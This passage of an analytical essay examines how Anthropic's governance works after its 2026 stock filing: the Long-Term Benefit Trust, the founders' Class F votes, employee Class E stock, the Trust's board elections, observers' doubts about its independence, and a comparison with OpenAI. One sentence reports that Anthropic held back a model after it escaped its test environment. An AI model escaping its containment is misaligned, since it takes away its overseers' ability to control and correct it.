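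After a close reading of the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees". The founders vote through Class F stock and the employees through Class E. That reading is right only if changing the Trust is one of the "certain limited matters" on which Class E holders can vote.

The S-1's cover page does not list those matters, but other sources give similar descriptions. Popular AI says Class E stock votes on "specified protections". A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' stock as a source of tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

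Anthropic is unlikely to add the employees' votes to everybody else's and keep the 85% threshold. In the example above, the founders' 501 Class F votes and the employees' votes would together reach 85% only if employees had more than 2,300 votes, over twice as many as all other stockholders combined. Employees probably vote as a separate group, so that their approval and the founders' majority together replace the trustees' consent. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it would explain why Anthropic created a class of stock with votes and no financial value.

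The power to overrule the Trust therefore lies mainly with insiders. Outside investors almost certainly cannot do it unless the founders join them or fail to agree among themselves. The founders, on Mowshowitz's reading, need only the employees. This largely answers Stein-Perlman's fear that investors would control the Trust, but it raises a similar worry about the founders, several of whom run the company the trustees are supposed to help oversee. If the Class T directors tried to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, he and three other founders could direct the Founder LLC's vote against the Trust, though they would still have to persuade the employees.

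The founders also have a large financial stake. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article from October 2026, gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make each founder's shares worth about $21 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which should make the share price matter less to them, but each would still keep more than $4 billion. Employees' approval is a real check on the founders, though many employees probably own shares too, and all of them work for a company the founders lead.

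### What happens when the founders leave

A co-founder can lose a place in the Founder LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a copy of a Reuters article. The limit on selling is loose, and Lichtenberg calculates that founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say. The Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Reuters reports that successors count toward the three, so the arrangement could last a long time.

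KSL reports that once Class F is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. The staggered terms make it harder for outsiders to take over the board quickly. The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

That may be too simple. Without Class F, the 49.9% cap on the Class A vote would also disappear, and outside investors could own most of the votes that count. If the failsafe amendment still existed, they might then be able to reach a supermajority without any founder's help. According to KSL, the S-1 provides that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose even if the Trust lost its Class T share to someone with no commitment to that purpose.

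## Whether outside observers consider the Trust independent

The Trust could be independent of Anthropic's investors without being independent of its management, and observers often assess only one of these in any depth. Most of those who wrote about the Trust in 2026 thought investors had little influence over the trustees, but they were more concerned about the founders' influence.

### The directors the Trust has elected

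The best public evidence of the trustees' independence is whom they have elected to the board and how quickly. By October 2026 they had elected four people.

| Director | Background | Joined the board | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
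| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | February 2026 | Safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Safety and risk committee |

None of the four came from Anthropic's management or joined as an investor's representative. Holders of voting preferred stock elected a separate director, Yasmin Razavi, to represent investors. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had chosen him, so loops had to work out by elimination that the Trust had.

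The trustees were slow to fill the board seats under their control. Time magazine reported in May 2024 that they would be able to elect two of the five directors from that July and three from November. They elected their second director in May 2025 and their third in February 2026. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust's directors became a majority when Narasimhan joined in April 2026, about 17 months after November 2024, when Time had reported that the trustees would be able to elect a majority.

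That majority lasted only weeks, until Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His seat was still empty in early October, which left Dario Amodei able to break tied votes.

Slow searches don't prove that the trustees deferred to anybody, since few people are both qualified to direct a company this large and free of conflicts, and the Trust itself was short of members for much of the time. But every delay left the founders and the investors' director with more weight on the board than the 2023 plan intended, and trustees eager to use their power would probably have moved faster.

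Investors also had some protection against a Trust majority. loops notes that earlier versions of the charter required certain matters, listed in a private agreement, to have the approval of either 61% of the directors or the preferred stockholders' director. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the Trust's four directors could not have approved such a matter alone. The September 2026 charter no longer contained this rule.

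The Trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management or its investors. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, mentions that Anthropic once held back a model after it escaped its test environment, but presents this as the company's decision. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees have had no serious disagreement with management, have settled disagreements in private, or are reluctant to object.

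### The complaint about secret rules

Until late October 2026, critics could also complain that the trust agreement was secret. In the article that Bilanz published in German on October 22, The Wall Street Journal called the Trust opaque and wrote that it had enormous influence over the company under undisclosed rules.

In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman suspected that the unpublished terms left the Trust too weak to do anything stockholders disliked. The Journal had nearly the opposite concern, describing a strong Trust whose rules prospective investors could not check. Publishing the agreement would help with both complaints.

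Anthropic published the trust agreement four days after the Journal's article. Rijo lists it as Exhibit 99.1 among the 33 exhibits to the S-1, next to the founders' agreement. Complaints from before October 26 that the rules are secret are therefore out of date. That includes one made earlier that month by loops, who had expected that the stock listing might make the documents public and thought a delay of a month or two "not that bad".

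The delay since 2023 is harder to excuse, because Anthropic was asking the public to rely on the Trust throughout that time. Companies must file important agreements before going public, so the publication isn't strong evidence that Anthropic has become more open.

loops had also wanted to see the Voting Agreement. Rijo's inventory has no document by that name, though it does include a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement. Voting agreements among a private company's stockholders usually end when it goes public, so the old one may no longer matter.

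Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, including the revenue targets on which some of Google's funding depends. So although outsiders can now read the trustees' rules, they can't work out how much funding Anthropic would risk by delaying a model.

### Observers who think investors have little power

Reuters wrote, in an article on the S-1 that KSL also carried, that Anthropic "has insulated itself from investor pressure". It was describing the whole structure, including the founders' votes, rather than the Trust alone. Anthropic declined to comment.

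Mowshowitz broadly agrees. He expects the founders, not outside investors, to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely".

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, explained what such insulation is for in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press article, using Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh interests besides those of stockholders. At Anthropic, they would also be less afraid of losing their seats for refusing an offer, since stockholders can't replace the Class T directors by an ordinary vote.

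Neela Hummel, a financial planner who runs a wealth management firm, praised Anthropic's arrangement for separating "two roles we usually conflate: economics and stewardship" (How Is Incorruptible Going?, *Neela Hummel on Anthropic*, 2026). Public stockholders get the financial returns, while a body with a duty to the mission elects most of the board. Her description fits the Trust well, but it doesn't fit the founders, who have both large shareholdings and a majority of the general vote. Her comment was a brief LinkedIn post rather than a study of the agreements.

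### Observers who think investors have too little power

Advocates for investors object to this arrangement. Kahn reports that critics say the Trust and the founders' extra votes would together leave public stockholders little say over the company's strategy. ABC News similarly reports that stockholders tend to dislike public benefit corporations because the form gives more power to the board.

The plan for the period after the founders leave also conflicts with what many investors want. KSL notes that most large US companies now elect all their directors every year, which makes them more responsive to stockholders on matters such as executive pay. Anthropic would instead move to staggered three-year terms. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large US pension funds, has long asked companies that list with unequal voting rights to end them within seven years, but Anthropic's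 founders could keep theirs for much longer.

The listing also ended investors' guaranteed place on the board, because the founders now decide who fills all three seats that the Trust does not.

These critics fear that investors can do little if the founders or the trustees make poor decisions and defend them by appealing to the mission. They aren't worried that trustees will secretly favor investors. Anthropic answers in the S-1 that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That explains why the founders want control but gives investors no remedy if the founders are wrong. Still, Anthropic disclosed the arrangement before it sold any shares to the public, and investors were free not to buy them.

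### Pressure that does not depend on votes

Other observers doubt that voting rules settle whether the Trust is independent. The New York Times predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars (also published in The Irish Times as *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). A company that keeps needing money has to listen to the people who provide it, regardless of their voting power.

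Mowshowitz's reading of the accounts makes this look less urgent. He found that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The listing then raised a record $81.3 billion, and a separate private sale raised $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

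But Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Even if all the new money went to the company, it would have less than $240 billion on hand, so most of the rest would have to come from future revenue, loans or share sales. A cautious decision that hurt revenue would make all three harder to get. The trustees would lose no money themselves, but they could reasonably worry that Anthropic couldn't pay for its mission.

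NPR reports that critics expect Anthropic's stock market listing to test its commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. At the stock exchange on the first day of trading, Dario Amodei said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. He was describing Anthropic's culture, which the Trust is supposed to protect if it weakens.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". She gave the example of competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, which might lead American companies to loosen their own. That pressure would come from customers, and trustees would face it equally whether or not they held shares.

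In 2020, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School and Lucian Bebchuk argued that corporate leaders have little incentive to protect other groups at stockholders' expense, partly because stockholders elect directors and partly because leaders' pay often depends on the share price. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier (2026) discussed with Tallarita the decision to give power to disinterested trustees and what would make safety commitments last when they conflict sharply with profit. By the 2020 paper's reasoning, the Trust removes much of the pressure from elections but does nothing about pay in stock.

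### Doubts about independence from management

Kevin Frazier, who hosted that podcast and directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, raised a different doubt in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He called the Trust "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the people selected. In his view, the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. This worry has weakened, since only Neil Buddy Shah remains from that first group.

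Anthropic said in July 2026 that the trustees are independent of management as well as investors. But the facts it gave in support all concern money, and they do little to show that trustees would stand up to executives they regularly advise and consult.

Because the Trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent committee for nominations and governance. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and, according to the S-1, the chair of its board, on that committee. The committee can't take the election of Class T directors away from the trustees, so the direct harm may be small. Still, a structure meant to give outsiders more control over the board has let an executive fill a role that Nasdaq normally reserves for independent directors.

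Kreps worried about independence of mind, describing Silicon Valley as an echo chamber whose members really believe their work is for the good of humanity. Trustees could hold that belief without owning any shares. ABC News also reports that, according to experts, Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. If the company sets the standard, trustees may find it hard to show that management has fallen short.

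Anthropic has partly addressed this in its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the first of a planned annual series. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Anthropic chose the report's five goals and assessed itself against them, and the Trust contributed a two-page commentary at the end. The commentary gives the trustees a regular place to disagree in public, but Anthropic produces the report.

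Mowshowitz's complaint that the Trust is not an AI safety body is also more about management than investors. None of the four directors the trustees chose is an AI safety specialist, which gives his complaint some support. He also thinks the S-1 plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### The comparison with OpenAI

Stokel-Walker asked who could stop an AI company from releasing a dangerous model. Frazier told him that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on such a decision. OpenAI has a clearer rule, set out in an agreement with California's attorney general, that lets a safety committee of its nonprofit foundation halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, while Anthropic's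 Trust elects four of seven.

Anthropic compares better than OpenAI on financial independence. OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the company, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, said of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the problem by keeping the safety committee's chair off the commercial board. In September 2026 the foundation also appointed as a director Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, who attends the commercial board only as a non-voting observer.

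OpenAI's history also shows the risk of relying on formal powers. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, and investors could not vote to remove them. But employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. If Anthropic's Class T directors tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, they could face a similar revolt, and Anthropic's employees, unlike OpenAI's in 2023, would also have votes.
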